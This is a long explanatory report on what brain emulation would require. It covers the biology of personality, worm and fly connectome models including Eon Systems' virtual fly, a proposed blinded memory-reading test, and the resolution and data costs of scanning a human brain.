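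When damage to a brain region changes a trait, it shows that the trait depends on that region, but not that differences in the region's wiring explain why healthy people differ. Identical twins start life with virtually the same DNA sequence, yet their personalities differ, so something other than the sequence must carry part of the difference. Wiring and synaptic strengths are the obvious candidates, because experience and chance events in development change both. Chemical marks on DNA could also contribute.

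### Inherited differences in molecules

According to Schwaba and colleagues, comparisons of identical and fraternal twins suggest that genetic differences account for 30 to 60% of the variation in personality traits. *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality* cites an estimate of about 40% from a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people. Growing up in the same home seems to add almost nothing. The remainder includes individual experience, chance and errors in the questionnaires.

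The genetic part consists of many tiny effects. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) analysed data from up to 1.14 million people and found 1,260 variants linked to the five traits. Together, all common variants explained only 4.8 to 9.3% of the variation in measured scores. The gap between this and the twin estimates probably reflects rare variants, interactions between genes, and the use of short, unreliable questionnaires.

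Heritability does not show that an emulation needs molecular data. A gene might affect personality by guiding the growth of connections before birth, and a scan of the adult wiring would then already contain its effect. Or it might alter a receptor, ion channel or enzyme that affects every thought the person has, which a wiring diagram would miss. Both probably happen. Two of the genes most often linked to personality, CADM2 and FOXP2, are involved in synaptic plasticity, especially in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a region important for learning from rewards. Schwaba and colleagues suggest that the genes may influence this learning. If so, the wiring contains their past effects, but an emulation would also have to reproduce their continuing effects to go on learning as the original person did.

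### Neuromodulators, hormones and the body

Neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine spread through large parts of the brain and change how neurons respond to other signals. Drugs that alter neuromodulators can change personality traits. In a 2009 trial, Tony Tang and colleagues gave 240 people with depression either the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo or cognitive therapy. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally. The ratios are large partly because the placebo group's traits hardly changed.

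Paroxetine blocks the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes serotonin from synapses. Schwaba and colleagues report that nearly all findings linking single genes to differences in personality failed to replicate. Such findings had led researchers to think that common variants of the transporter's gene explained differences in anxiety. So a drug that blocks the transporter can change personality, even though ordinary inherited differences in the transporter have no reliably detectable effect. A brain that grows up with a slightly unusual transporter may adjust to it. The failed replications are a reason to be cautious about claims that a single variant of another gene, such as the one for the enzyme COMT, shapes how a person thinks.

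The evidence about hormones and the rest of the body is thinner. Thyroid disease can make people anxious or depressed, so an emulation would need roughly normal hormone signals. But genetic variants linked to activity in the brain account for a disproportionate share of the heritability of personality, while those linked to activity in the thyroid, blood or skin account for essentially none. Inherited differences between people's bodies therefore seem to have little effect on personality. An emulation could probably use a generic body, adjusted for long-term conditions such as chronic pain or a hormone disorder.

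### Forward dynamics and update rules

The molecules that affect personality could act on the forward dynamics (F), which produce the next moment's activity, on the update rules (U), which change the synapses afterwards, or on both:

next activity = F(present activity, input, strengths)

next strengths = present strengths + U(activity, strengths, chemistry)

U includes the growth and loss of synapses as well as changes in their strength. Most existing models of whole worm and fly brains keep the strengths fixed, so they have no U.

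Biologists understand F much better than U. They can record a neuron's response to an input and compare it with a model's response. To measure U fully, they would have to observe the molecules in the same synapses before and after days of natural activity, but the highest-resolution methods destroy the tissue. Imaging dendritic spines in a living animal misses most of the chemistry that changes them.

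### Would a copy drift away from the original?

Suppose an emulation of a particular person is built from an excellent scan, with an accurate F but a slightly wrong U. It would begin with the person's memories and habits and would at first react as the person would. But each new experience would change it a little differently from how it would have changed the original. After months, it might resemble the same person after long use of a drug, recognisable but more anxious, impulsive or emotionally flat.

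A simple learning rule shows how this could happen. Let V be someone's expectation, from 0 to 1, that a stranger will be friendly. After each meeting, V moves towards the outcome r, which is 1 if the stranger was friendly and 0 if not:

V → V + a(r − V)

Suppose a is 0.01 and half of all strangers are friendly, so V stays near 0.5. The emulation also starts at 0.5, but an error in its update rule makes a equal to 0.012 after an unfriendly meeting. On average, its expectation moves towards

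0.01 / (0.01 + 0.012) ≈ 0.45

and covers half that distance in about 63 meetings. On the first day, nobody could tell the two apart. With a more serious error that doubled the effect of unfriendly meetings, the expectation would settle at 0.33, and friends would probably notice.

Here the drift stops by itself, but other errors could keep growing. If a faulty rule strengthened every synapse by 1% a day and nothing opposed it, the synapses would be 38 times as strong after a year. Real neurons have mechanisms that keep their overall activity within limits. An emulation would need those too, or it could end up in a state that no living brain could reach.

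The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, however, because drugs do not affect only the update rules. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation, but they also make people drowsy within an hour, which is a change in F. An emulation with the wrong chemistry might therefore be abnormal from the start. A wrong value for a common ion channel would affect neurons everywhere, whereas a lesion leaves the surviving neurons normal. This difference weakens the argument, made by some people, that F must be robust because patients can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak.

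Some change is expected, since the original person would have changed too, and even perfect copies would grow apart if they had different experiences. Drift is a problem when it goes beyond that, especially in a consistent direction. Researchers could look for it by running several copies through similar experiences and having people who knew the original rate their personalities at intervals. They could then correct the rule and restart from the original scan, but the restarted copy would lose everything it had learned since. Drift would matter most if people wanted an emulation because they trusted the original's character.

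### A genome or a molecular scan?

Personality's sensitivity to molecules does not mean that a scan must record the molecular state of every synapse. Paroxetine acts on the same protein throughout the brain, so its effects show that the protein's general properties matter, but not that each synapse has its own setting that a scan must read. Researchers could learn these general properties from other brains. Where the properties vary between people for genetic reasons, researchers could find the variant in a blood sample, since nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genome. At two bits for each of its three billion letters, a genome takes up about 750 megabytes, far less than the 50 terabytes estimated for synaptic strengths.

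But nobody can yet turn a genome into update rules, and even predicting traits from DNA works poorly. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* found that genetic scores explained only 1 to 3% of the variation in each trait among 4,532 people. This isn't a fair test of the proposal, because the scores used only DNA, while an emulation would also have the adult's wiring. But it does show how far researchers are from understanding what most of the variants do.

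A genome also does not show how much of each protein a cell is making, an amount that can change with stress, illness or medication. Samples could provide some of this information. Measuring 100 kinds of molecule in each of 1,000 combinations of cell type and brain region would give 100,000 numbers, compared with 10¹⁶ for measuring them at each of 10¹⁴ synapses.

Molecular measurements from a sample of synapses would not be enough if a synapse's own history affects how readily it changes. Two synapses of the same type and size might respond differently to the same activity because one has more active kinase left over from earlier learning. Both could follow the same update rule, but applying it would require a molecular measurement at each synapse. Biologists could test this by giving matched synapses in one animal the same stimulation. If cell type, region and visible structure predicted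 nearly all the differences in how much they changed, a molecular scan of every synapse would add little.

On present evidence, copying a personality requires the wiring and connection strengths of the whole brain, the person's genome, and probably samples of brain chemistry with a record of medication and hormone disorders. The case for the wiring is strong because damage to particular circuits reliably changes character. The genome is worth having because it is small and easy to obtain, but nobody knows how much it would improve an emulation that already had the right wiring. We are least certain whether sampled chemistry is enough, because no experiment has yet followed a copied brain long enough to see whether its personality lasts.

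## What have models of worm and fly brains shown about the detail required?

The closest things to brain emulations so far are computer models of the brains of two small animals, the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Researchers have a wiring map, or connectome, for both animals, so they can build models from these maps and compare them with living animals. These comparisons are the best available test of how much wiring alone can explain.

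### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

Biologists published a nearly complete connectome of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues note that models built on the worm's wiring now reproduce specific behaviours, but nobody has made a faithful emulation of the whole animal.

An electron microscope can show that one neuron forms twelve synapses on another, but it can't show how strong they are or reliably show whether they excite or inhibit. The genes a neuron uses offer clues, but these can mislead. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron called AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its partner with the transmitter glutamate, yet excites it through a neuropeptide. Neuropeptides are small protein-like messengers that can drift through tissue to any cell with a matching receptor, so a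 neuron can use them to signal to cells it has no synapse with.

To find out how signals travel, Randi and colleagues bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow when active. They held 113 worms still, switched on one neuron at a time for half a second or less, and watched the others for 30 seconds. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head, about two-thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

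The team compared these responses with those of a model built from the connectome's synapse counts, with the sign of each connection inferred from gene expression. Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to respond more, so the wiring matters. But across all pairs, the model's R² was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The team then fitted the sign and strength of each connection to the measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The fit improved but was still poor, so wrong signs and strengths were probably not the only problem.

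Missing neuropeptide signals were another reason the responses did not match the wiring. In 18 mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, the match was somewhat better. Randi and colleagues also found 53 pairs of neurons in which the second responded to the first in normal worms but not in the mutants, which suggests that these pairs communicate entirely outside the wiring. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as those between other pairs, so neuropeptides do more than slowly adjust a worm's mood or alertness.

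Other things could have worsened the fit. The engineered worms crawled at less than a fifth of the normal speed, the model used simplified neurons, and the connectomes came from different worms. Responses also varied between trials, sometimes in sign. But some of the mismatch doesn't depend on any model, because many pairs of neurons joined directly by synapses showed no response.

Molecular annotation could supply some of the missing information. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines gene expression data with tests of which peptides bind which receptors to produce a draft map of peptide signaling. If neurons of one type use the same peptides in every worm, researchers could make such a map once and reuse it. The problem may also be smaller in mammals. Randi and colleagues suggest that signaling by diffusion suits the worm's tiny body and might be slower or weaker in a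 large brain.

Randi and colleagues predicted which neurons would be active together in undisturbed worms more accurately from the neural responses they had measured than from the anatomical model. A later model, in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, covers only a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. With no input, the model settles into a state that favours forward movement, a bias that earlier work also found in the worm's network.

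### A fly model with one free parameter

Wiring alone has done much better in the fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons using the connectome of one female fly's brain. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses the resulting charge and fires if its voltage reaches a threshold:

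dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is its recent input. When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it contacts rises by 0.275 millivolts per excitatory synapse or falls by the same amount per inhibitory one. The receiving neuron fires at −45 millivolts and then resets. Because g fades faster than v responds, a sudden rise in g raises the voltage by at most 16% of that amount. A resting neuron therefore needs input from about 160 excitatory synapses at once to rise the 7 millivolts to its threshold.

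The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. The other electrical constants came from earlier work and are the same for every neuron. Software used the microscope images to predict which transmitter each neuron releases, and that prediction determined whether the neuron's synapses excite or inhibit in the model.

The team mainly tested the circuit that makes a fly extend its proboscis, or mouthpart, when it tastes sugar. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection weights, that neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

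In a broader test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the movements with the model's predictions:

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95%. Always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87%, because most types don't move the proboscis. More informatively, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do, with one false positive. Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of all 164 predictions they could test were consistent with experiments, or 84% excluding this screen.

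Some of the successes were new discoveries. The model predicted that taste neurons called Ir94e would inhibit feeding unless the sugar was very strong. Experiments confirmed this, although researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, the model also correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons would not activate a cell, even though it forms 78 synapses on that cell.

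The failures had identifiable causes. Neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. In a real fly, the same neuron may inhibit others that are already firing. The model also has no neuropeptides, and it wrongly predicted that Usnea neurons would be unnecessary for feeding. Blocking neuropeptide processing in these neurons impaired feeding, as did silencing them altogether.

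The worm and fly results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies ran different tests. Randi and colleagues tested the size of the response in every pair of neurons, whereas Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied circuits. Shiu and colleagues also warned that their model's absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. An emulation would need to pass a test like the one Randi and colleagues used, which is harder.

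### Why many models fit the same wiring

Suppose a signal passes from an input to neuron A with strength a, and from A to neuron B with strength b. If an input of 1 produces a response of 6 in B, then ab = 6. Strengths of 1 and 6, 2 and 3, or 3 and 2 would all fit, and a wiring diagram doesn't show which pair is correct. But if we also record from A and find a response of 2, then a must be 2 and b must be 3.

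The same ambiguity affects large models. In *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome* (2015), Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues argue that even the best connectivity data don't fully specify a realistic network of spiking neurons. They narrowed the possibilities by requiring that activity neither die out nor become unstable, which was enough to produce realistic activity in the model's layers and areas.

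Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, instead used the circuit's function to estimate what the connectome left unknown. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The connectome gave the number of synapses, and gene expression data showed whether they excite or inhibit. That left 734 unknown values, mainly the strength of a single synapse between each pair of types. The team set these by training the model to detect motion in video clips.

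They did this 50 times, and the resulting models did not all work in the same way. The responses of one cell type, T4c, fell into three groups:

| T4c responds most to | Average error in detecting motion |
|---|---|
| Upward motion (as in real flies) | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No particular direction | 5.357 |

The group of models with the correct direction performed best, but only 0.4% better than the group with the direction reversed. Measurements in living flies show that T4c cells prefer upward motion, and this single fact separates the groups far more clearly. The models that got T4c right also gave the correct responses for two of the cell types that feed into it, so a recording from one type of neuron can be enough to establish how others behave.

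Lappalainen and colleagues trained their models without recordings, yet the typical prediction of their ten best models was right for all 32 cell types known to prefer either brightening or darkening. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknowns also did well on that test, but they predicted responses to motion poorly. Good predictions also required distinguishing between cell types. When the team treated all excitatory types as one type and all inhibitory types as another, the predictions were about as poor as with random values.

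Training a model on a task is a limited way to recover what a brain scan misses. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 artificial networks on four tasks. Networks trained on the same task had more similar activity when the task was harder, but their connection weights differed more. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a model has the right synaptic strengths.

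If two neurons always fire together just before a third, researchers can't tell from a passive recording which of them drives it, but they can find out by switching on one at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore call for more experiments that disturb particular neurons, like those Randi and colleagues ran.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Eon Systems published a technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

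The company connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model and Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, and the activity of a few output neurons changes what the body does. For example, two types of neuron control steering and another controls forward speed.

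Much of the simulated fly's behaviour comes from outside the connectome. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn a command such as "forward" into leg movements. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from the brain to the body, and Eon's model uses only a handful. The visual model barely affects behaviour, and Eon calls it somewhat "decorative".

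Neither document describes a test of the virtual fly that could have produced the 91%. The figure is the same as Shiu and colleagues' score for the brain model without a body. If the 91% came from there, it measures the accuracy of predictions about feeding and grooming circuits, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. There is no standard way to score an emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, so a percentage means little without a description of the test.

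Two weeks after the announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team posted a deliberately absurd counterexample, described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked even with a worm's nervous system, so realistic walking is poor evidence that a brain model is right. Eon chose its links between brain and body by hand, but in both cases a trained component could supply most of the skill.

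Eon could address this by replacing the connectome with a random network and checking whether the behaviour persists. Shiu and colleagues ran this kind of control for the feeding circuit by shuffling the weights, but nobody has published one for the virtual fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly", and Eon writes in its technical account that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough.

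### The complete male nervous system

Eon's brain model has no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains most of the neurons that move its legs and wings. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), published in *Cell* in September 2026, presents a newer map that includes both the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image the tissue at a resolution of 8 nanometres. Correcting the software's tracing of 166,691 neurons took an estimated 44 person-years.

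"Complete" refers only to the neurons, since many synapses still lack a known partner. Only 40.1% of the detected connections have a corrected neuron at both ends. If the gaps are spread evenly, the relative strengths of the connections should still be about right. If they mostly affect certain kinds of neurons, a model would contain a shared error that does not average out.

The map makes it possible to trace signals from the senses to the muscles, but a model that uses the map may not reproduce that whole path. Soon after the map's release, people posted videos in which the fly's brain appeared to play computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demonstration had learned a single track of the rhythm game, failed on others and made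 little use of its visual input.

### Innate behaviour is not memory

None of these models has passed a test of stored memory. Shiu and colleagues used the wiring of one fly to predict when others would eat sugar or clean their antennae, which flies don't have to learn to do. Such predictions can work only for features that flies share, whereas an individual's memories lie in the features that differ. Flies do share a great deal. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to types in earlier maps of other flies.

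Shiu and colleagues' model could also miss a memory that the scanned fly had. It measures the strength of a connection by counting synapses, and treats every synapse as equally strong. If learning had weakened some synapses without removing them, the model would not include that change. The virtual fly also can't form new long-term memories, because it has no rules for changing the strength of its connections.

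No one appears to have read a specific learned memory from a connectome. Uytiepo and colleagues mapped synapses in mice that had learned to fear a box, but they had tagged the active neurons and knew what the mice had learned. Goldt and colleagues recovered stored patterns from maps of connections, but only in simulated networks.

### A blinded test

Flies would be good subjects for such an attempt because they can learn to avoid an odour paired with electric shocks. Much of this memory depends on the mushroom body, a brain region where learning changes the synapses between odour-responsive neurons and a small set of output neurons. Analysts would therefore know which synapses to examine, and the team would not have to reconstruct ten whole nervous systems, which might take 440 person-years at the male map's rate.

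The team would assign closely related flies at random to two groups. One group would receive shocks with odour A but not with odour B, and the other the reverse. Every fly would smell the same odours and receive the same number of shocks, so general stress could not reveal which group it was in. After at least a day, a brief choice test would confirm which flies remembered. The team would preserve their brains, scan them in random order and replace their labels with codes.

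Separate analysts would practise on some labelled scans and then commit to an answer for each of ten unlabelled ones before seeing the key. They would get nine or more right by guessing only about 1% of the time (11/1,024).

Success would show that the scan contains a trace of the memory, but not that anyone understands it, because software can learn to sort two groups of brains by some incidental difference. A harder version would test emulation itself on a small scale. The analysts would get no labelled scans from trained flies, so they would have to build a working model from each scan, present it with both odours and see which one it avoided. They could use recordings from other flies to set the model's general parameters.

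Researchers could also use the same brains to test how much detail is necessary. One team would receive only the wiring, another would receive the wiring and the size of each synapse, and a third would receive all of this plus molecular annotation. If only the third team succeeded, that would be strong evidence that a purely structural scan is not enough for this kind of memory.

If all three failed, either the scans would lack the information or the analysts would not know how to read it. To narrow this down, the organisers could include extra flies whose relevant synapses they had artificially weakened by a known amount. If the analysts could not find even that change, the scan or the analysis would need improving first. If they found it but could not identify the learned odour, the memory might consist of smaller changes, or of something the scan did not record.

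## What would a scan of a human brain have to record, and at what cost?

The worm and fly models don't settle how much detail a human emulation needs, so anyone planning a scan has to start from an estimate. The best-known options are the eleven levels listed in the 2008 roadmap, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted from a proposal by John Fiala, a participant in their workshop. From level 4 onwards, each level adds detail to the last.

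| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in general terms, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole brain areas and the links between them |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron |
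| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene activity |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins are assembled into larger units |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

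In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought that the first emulations might need some elements of levels 8 and 9. Fiala expected level 4 to be the minimum for capturing an individual brain, but thought that level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to include all the effects of ion channels and chemical signals. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute used an estimate centred on level 5, but that estimate came from the same workshop, so it isn't independent evidence.

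These levels describe how detailed the model is, and the scan can be finer or coarser. For example, the number of active kinases at a synapse belongs to level 7 or 8. If that number sets the strength of the synapse, a scan has to detect it, but the emulation could then store the strength as a single value and run at level 4. Conversely, a level 6 model could take most of its chemical data from other brains, so the scan would not have to record all of it. Randal Koene raised a related objection in his interview with MIRI, saying that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not address how to work out what an unknown component does.

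### What each account of memory would require

The requirements for the scan depend more directly on where the brain stores memories. Researchers usually ask for voxels (the small blocks that make up a three-dimensional image) 10 to 20 nanometres wide, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, because the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres across. The other resolutions in the table are rough estimates based on the size of the structures, since nobody has yet read a memory from any of them.

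| If memory lies in | Feature to detect | Scan resolution | Molecular annotation | Possible method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections only | Which neurons form synapses with which | 10–20 nm | None, or AMPA receptors if silent synapses matter | Electron microscopy or expansion microscopy |
| Connections and their strength | The same, plus the size of each synapse | About 10 nm | Receptor counts in samples, to convert size into strength | Either method, plus recordings from similar tissue |
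| Specific synaptic proteins | The amount and state of kinases such as CaMKII and PKMζ | 20–50 nm, to match proteins to synapses | A label for each protein or state | Expansion microscopy with repeated staining |
| Excitability | The types, numbers and positions of ion channels | About 100 nm | Labels for the main channels, or gene activity in each cell | Expansion microscopy, or reading RNA in place |
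| Marks on DNA and histones | Chemical marks at particular sites in each nucleus | A few micrometres, to tell nuclei apart | A reading of each site | None yet for a whole mapped brain |
| Nets around neurons | The position and size of the holes | 20–50 nm | A label for the nets | Expansion microscopy |

Every row also requires the wiring from the first row, because knowing how much PKMζ a synapse contains is of little use unless we also know which neurons it connects. So the coarser resolutions don't make the whole scan cheaper, but they could make the extra molecular images cheaper than the structural image.

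### Electron microscopy

To prepare a brain for electron microscopy, technicians treat the preserved tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make membranes and dense clusters of protein stand out. They then either cut the tissue into slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick and pass a beam of electrons through each slice, or repeatedly image the surface of a solid block and remove a thin layer with a knife or a beam of ions. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives very fine resolution in depth but takes longer.

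Even rare tracing errors matter because a neuron crosses so many images. A one-millimetre axon passes through 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. If the software had a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing the axon at each slice, it would follow only 37% of such axons to the end. Proofreaders look for places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two into one.

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. They can image up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in short bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the average at 100 to 200 million, including stoppages and sample changes. At the higher rate, twenty microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain.

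Electron microscope images show very little chemistry and tend to miss gap junctions, which connect cells directly and electrically and are only about 2 nanometres wide. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single image may be compatible with many different synaptic responses, including no response.

### Expansion microscopy

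Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate details closer than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians soak a thin section of preserved brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, with the proteins anchored in place. They soften the tissue so it can stretch, then add water to make the gel swell. They can embed the swollen sample in further gels and repeat the process, enlarging it 16 times or more in each direction. Details that were 20 nanometres apart are then at least 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to separate.

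Fluorescent dyes make the structure visible. Some attach to nearly all proteins and produce an image much like an electron microscope's. Others are attached to antibodies, each of which binds to one particular protein. Using both kinds on the same sample can show the shape of a synapse and some of the molecules in it.

In 2025 a method called LICONN showed that such images can be sharp enough to trace neurons densely. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its developers enlarged mouse cortex about 16 times and reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. They imaged roughly a million cubic micrometres in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope, and traced the neurons about as accurately as with electron microscopy. They also labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and trained software to predict the locations of some of these proteins from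 the structure alone. If such predictions also worked for the proteins that matter to memory, a scan would need fewer labels.

In expansion microscopy, an antibody reveals only the protein it binds, so unlabelled molecules stay invisible. The gel can also swell unevenly and distort the tissue. Enlarging a sample 16 times in each direction multiplies its volume by 4,096, so a human brain of 1.2 litres would become about 5,000 litres of gel, far more than anyone has attempted.

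Repeated staining can reveal more proteins. In a method called multiExR, researchers stain the sample for some proteins, photograph it, stain it again for others and align the images. They have located more than 20 proteins in one sample of mouse brain, with a typical alignment error of 25 to 39 nanometres. That is precise enough to match a protein to a synapse, but the gap between the two sides of a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres, so a protein could appear on the wrong side.

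### Protein barcodes and X-rays

Protein labels can also make neurons easier to trace. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to give neurons genes for 18 harmless marker proteins, and each neuron makes a different combination. If software loses an axon at a damaged slice, it can look for the same combination on the other side. In about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with these labels as with a single colour, and the method could bridge gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

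If each of the 18 proteins is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so around 270 would share each combination, though most of these would be far enough apart to distinguish by position. Getting the genes into every neuron is harder. One recent virus, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. Neurons must also be alive to make the proteins, so barcodes cannot help with an already preserved human brain.

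X-rays can pass through much thicker samples than electrons can, so the brain would need less slicing. The SYNAPSE collaboration, a group of X-ray facilities in Asia and the Pacific, has reached one cubic millimetre per minute. At that rate, scanning a human brain would take a little over two years, but the images would have a resolution of 300 nanometres, too coarse to show synapses. Other X-ray methods can show single synapses, though only in small samples. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) describes an attempt to combine X-rays with expansion. The attempt produced the first X-ray images of cell bodies in expanded tissue, but the stain also stuck to other material, and the axons and dendrites were not visible.

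### From molecules to a working model

A molecular scan is useful only if someone can convert it into the numbers a model needs. Kording and colleagues propose to train software, which they call a compiler, to do this. Researchers would stimulate pieces of living tissue, record how their synapses and neurons respond, and then preserve and scan the same pieces. The software would learn to predict the responses from the scan and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Researchers could then apply it to scans of brains that nobody had recorded from.

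The training would probably require paired measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse, each under several conditions, such as different drugs. No such dataset exists yet. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where researchers can control the incoming light and record the outgoing spikes. They accept that the whole programme fails if the method fails even there.

It would make sense to do these experiments before scanning any human brain, because they would show which molecules improve the predictions and are therefore worth labelling. If researchers scanned the brain first and later learned that they should have labelled another protein, they might have no usable tissue left to stain.

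### How far mouse projects have come

The largest mouse volume that researchers have densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It comes from MICrONS, a project that began in 2016, and contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and by January 2025 people had corrected the axons of only about 1,700 of the neurons. A human sample of similar size, from the temporal cortex, contains about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Its first release included only 104 neurons that people had corrected.

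In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million programme. One of its projects, led by the Allen Institute, aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain with two 91-beam microscopes. Another, led by Harvard, planned to map 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus. Changes in the agency's priorities appear to have affected the Harvard project's funding in early 2025, although Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work seemed to be continuing. Even if both projects succeed, together they will cover only about 4% of a mouse brain.

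Some of the field's experts are also moving towards smaller projects. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the map of the female fly's brain. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock now wants to make electron microscopy available to researchers who need to compare many smaller samples, instead of seeking another huge mapping project.

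### How much data?

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels that are 10 nanometres wide, so the whole brain contains

1.2 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels

At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). That is about 15% of all the digital storage that one forecast expected the world to have in 2025. Participants in the 2008 workshop agreed on voxels of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, which are only a quarter larger in volume and would therefore produce a similar amount of data.

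The total is very sensitive to resolution:

| Voxel width | Voxels in a human brain | Images at two bytes per voxel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nm | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 exabytes |
| 25 nm | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 150 exabytes |
| 10 nm | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.4 zettabytes |
| 1 nm | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2,400 zettabytes |

Making voxels ten times narrower multiplies their number by 1,000. Scanning a whole brain in enough detail to show the shapes of individual proteins would therefore be impractical with anything like present technology.

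The wiring itself takes up far less space than the images. Suppose the brain has 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and a file lists them under the neuron that sends the signal. Each entry then needs 37 bits to identify the receiving neuron, because 2³⁷ is enough to number 86 billion neurons, and about 5 bits for the strength:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 42 bits ≈ 7.1 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 0.9 petabytes

The images are almost three million times larger than the list of connections. Most of the list records which neurons connect, so storing each connection's strength in 10 bits instead of 5 would make it only 12% larger. Even a 4-bit reading for each of 20 proteins at every synapse would add only 1.7 petabytes. For molecular annotation, collecting the images is more expensive than storing the results.

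Marks on DNA would be an exception. Human DNA has roughly 28 million sites of the main kind where methyl groups attach. Recording one bit for each site in every neuron would take about 300 petabytes, over 300 times as much as the list of synapses.

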